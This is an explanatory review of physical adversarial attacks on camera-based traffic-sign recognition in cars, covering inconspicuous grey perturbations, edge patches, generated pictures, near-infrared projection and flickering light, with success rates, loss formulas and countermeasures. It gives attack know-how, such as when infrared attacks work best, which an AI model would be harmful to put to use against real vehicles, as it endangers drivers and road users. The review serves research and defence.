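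The attacker must therefore use coarser and stronger marks, which people can see. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) found in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that only relatively aggressive perturbations survived resizing and printing. They tried to make these marks look like ordinary wear.

### Grey marks that could pass for dirt

Morgulis and colleagues worked on speed limit signs, whose centre is black digits on white. Coloured specks there look like human interference, while grey ones might be dirt or sun damage. They added a penalty for colour to the attack's loss:

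L = (1 / 2HW) · (‖δ_R − δ_G‖₂ + ‖δ_R − δ_B‖₂)

Here δ_R, δ_G and δ_B are the red, green and blue parts of the perturbation, and H and W are the image's height and width. The penalty is zero if all three parts are equal. The best results came from weighting the penalty so heavily that it acted as a strict limit.

A chroma-shift attack tries to keep people from seeing the change, but the designers of these signs accept that people will see the marks and only hope that nobody finds them odd.

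Morgulis and colleagues field-tested altered signs on a production car with a commercial sign-recognition system, at a test track in the Negev desert. They had no access to the system's design and could observe only its output. They drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, at different times of day. About 40 per cent of the altered signs fooled the system, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

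The printed signs behind that figure were chosen from about 1,500 designs because they had reliably fooled another classifier, so an untested design would probably have succeeded much less often. The successes also include cases where the recognition system froze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues had not expected and could not explain. They counted the attack as a failure if the system ignored the sign, although that might also matter to a driver who relied on the system.

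They also found that the L1 and L2 norms did not reflect how visible the changes were, so they judged visibility by eye. They deliberately chose signs with a range of perturbation strengths, and the overall success rate does not show how well the faintest perturbations worked.

### A comparison with openly visible marks

Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, use a similar colour-consistency penalty, which adds up the squared differences between all three pairs of channels:

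L = (δ_R − δ_G)² + (δ_R − δ_B)² + (δ_G − δ_B)²

Adding 12 levels to all three channels incurs no penalty, while adding 12 to green alone incurs a penalty of 144 + 0 + 144 = 288. The penalty favours white, grey and black marks that resemble graffiti or dirt. A visible version, made for comparison, omits the colour penalty in its final stage.

Altered stop signs were printed and pinned to a white wall, and a camera was moved towards them. The table shows how often each classifier gave the particular wrong answer the attack was designed to produce. CNN-STN is a network that can straighten and rescale a sign before classifying it.

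| Classifier | Training signs | Inconspicuous marks | Visible marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | American | 100% | 100% |
| Large network | American | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| CNN-STN | American | 0% | 0% |
| Small network | German | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| Large network | German | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | German | 0% | 100% |

Visible marks did at least as well as inconspicuous ones in every row. The share of the effect lost by hiding the marks ranged from none for the small network trained on American signs to all of it for CNN-STN trained on German ones. The two versions also differed in how long and how fast the optimisation ran, so the colour penalty may not explain the whole gap.

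Three of the four attacks on CNN-STN failed on the wall, according to the table in Pavlitska and colleagues' paper, although their text reports that three worked. They suggest that the attacks may have failed because the changes were almost invisible. In their digital tests, most of the general-purpose classifiers were harder to fool than the small networks that researchers usually attack. High success rates against those small networks may therefore be weak evidence that the attacks would work on a modern car.

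### Patches around the edge

Another way to avoid suspicion is to leave the sign's symbol unchanged, since that is where drivers look. The edge patches in *The Outline of Deception* do this, so the number or arrow stays fully legible.

The limit on their average colour is loose. The penalty starts only at a difference of 12 CIELAB units, although differences above 10 are clearly noticeable on the paper's own scale. The paper describes this as a compromise between stealth and attack success.

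The evidence that the edge patches are stealthy comes only from image scores, not from human viewers. The patches average an SSIM of 0.929, but a conventional square patch, which people would easily see, scores higher, at 0.959, because it covers only about 3.5 per cent of the picture. The edge patches' score is therefore poor evidence that people would overlook them.

In a physical test, signs printed on A4 paper fooled the attacked classifier 78.3 per cent of the time and three other classifiers 43 to 52 per cent of the time. The photographs were taken from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, and the success rate fell as the distance grew. A4 paper is 21 cm wide, so the furthest photograph corresponds to viewing a 75 cm sign from about 5 metres. A car needs to recognise most signs from much further away.

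### Pictures that only the car takes for signs

DiffSign, an attack by Ma and colleagues, uses a text-to-image generator to make a new picture instead of altering a sign. A car recognises the picture as a traffic sign, but people take it for a logo or street art. The attack averaged 83.3 per cent success in physical tests across different distances, angles and lighting. On the two production cars, the overall rate was 97 per cent.

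In one study, 121 people looked at several kinds of picture and judged whether each contained a real sign and whether it was likely to appear in daily life. SIB is an older attack that optimises individual pixels, and NDD is an earlier text-to-image attack.

| Picture | "Contains a real sign" | "Likely in daily life" |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 90% | Not reported |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| NDD, without the word STOP | 26% | 18% |
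| NDD, with the word STOP | 68% | 63% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

DiffSign does well on the first question, since few people mistook its pictures for signs. The second result supports the claim of stealth less well, because most participants did not think the pictures likely to appear in daily life. Without a comparable figure for genuine signs or ordinary street art, it is hard to judge how low 41 per cent is. The question also differs from asking whether a picture looks suspicious, since a panda on a red octagon may be unusual without making anyone think of an attack on cars.

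A further experiment removed one feature at a time from generated stop signs. Without the word, only 19 per cent of human answers identified a stop sign, while the recognition model still found one 82 per cent of the time. Without the octagonal shape, the figures were 35 per cent for people and 62 per cent for the model. People therefore seem to rely most on the text, and the model more on shape and colour. However, the model's results come from only three pictures for each missing feature, and the model still found a stop sign 54 per cent of the time when all the features were supposed to have been removed.

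### Light that the camera registers and people do not

The attacks discussed so far use patterns that people see poorly or find unremarkable. Other attacks use near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Human eyes barely respond to it, but many camera sensors do. Enlarging the sign or standing closer does not help a person see the light.

Many cameras contain a filter that blocks infrared. According to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, a study by Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, car makers often leave it out because it adds cost, makes the camera perform worse in the dark and makes lane markings harder to detect. The study assumes a car that has no filter and relies on cameras alone. The researchers cast patterns of infrared light onto traffic signs, photographed the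 signs and gave the images to sign-recognition models. They did not test any manufacturer's own system, although they reported their findings to several manufacturers.

| Intended error | Indoors, stationary | Outdoors, stationary | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
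| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as a different one | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

Each stationary figure comes from ten patterns, so one failure lowers it by 10 percentage points. The figures for a moving car are shares of video frames, which makes the two kinds of test hard to compare. For safety reasons, Zimmer and colleagues did not drive faster than 30 km/h.

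Daylight is the attack's main weakness because it washes out the added light. The outdoor tests with a stationary camera were done at about 1,000 lux, typical of a dull day. In simulations with German signs, the rate at which stop signs were classified as speed limits fell from 76.4 per cent at 10 lux to 57.2 per cent at 3,000 and 1.3 per cent at 5,000. American signs were easier to attack, but their rate also fell, from 98.5 to 25.8 per cent. Direct sunlight usually exceeds 30,000 lux, so the attack as tested is mainly a threat at night, at dusk, indoors and under heavy cloud.

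A passer-by can't see an infrared pattern on a sign, but it shows up plainly in the camera's images. An investigator who looked at the recording would find it easily, and a driver whose display showed the camera picture might too.

### Countermeasures against infrared patterns

An infrared filter blocks the light that the attack uses, but it somewhat reduces night vision. A car could also carry one filtered and one unfiltered camera and compare their images, though Zimmer and colleagues did not test this. They tested common software defences on simulated attacks against German signs. Smoothing the image lowered the attacks' success rate from 95.2 per cent to between 62 and 68 per cent, and adversarial training lowered it to 62.9 per cent.

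Checking whether a sign keeps the same identity from frame to frame may not help much either. In one 163-frame video, the model gave the same wrong answer in all but one frame.

Their own detector uses the fact that traffic signs are simple. A segmentation model divides the picture of a sign into separate shapes, and the detector raises an alarm if it counts too many, since the infrared pattern adds shapes that a normal sign does not have. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision):

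F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a stationary camera, the detector's F1 was 99 per cent, and about 2 per cent of attacks still succeeded. From a moving car, F1 fell to 85 per cent and 25.3 per cent of attacks succeeded, probably because distant signs are small and hard to divide into shapes. The detector also flagged about one in thirty unaltered signs in the moving test. Almost every sign a car passes is genuine, so false alarms would far outnumber correct ones.

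Even these results may overstate how well the detector works. Zimmer and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using the same kind of images they scored, setting it at 22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving one. A real car would need a rule that worked at every distance. They also don't report testing the detector against an attacker who knows how it works and designs patterns to evade it.

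### Light that flickers too fast to see

A lamp that switches on and off fast enough looks steady to people. Zimmer and colleagues list modulated light among the known ways to introduce a perturbation through the camera itself.

The effect depends on the rolling shutter in many digital cameras, which exposes each row of the picture slightly later than the row above. If a light flashes ten times while the camera works down the frame, some rows collect more light than others, and the image can contain ten bright bands. A person looking at the same object sees even lighting. Ordinary LED lamps sometimes produce such bands in video too, so someone who found them in a recording might suspect a lighting fault before an attack.

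Long exposures weaken the effect. If each row collects light over several complete flashes, all rows receive nearly the same amount and the bands fade. The bands should therefore be weaker in dim surroundings, where cameras tend to use long exposures. Cameras need short exposures in bright daylight, but the daylight drowns out the added light, as it does with infrared.

A global shutter exposes all rows at once, which prevents bands, although the brightness of the whole frame may still vary. Some car cameras already use longer exposures to keep LED traffic lights from appearing dark between flashes, and this should also weaken the bands. Two rolling-shutter cameras that read their rows at different times would record the bands on different parts of the same sign, and software could check for the mismatch.
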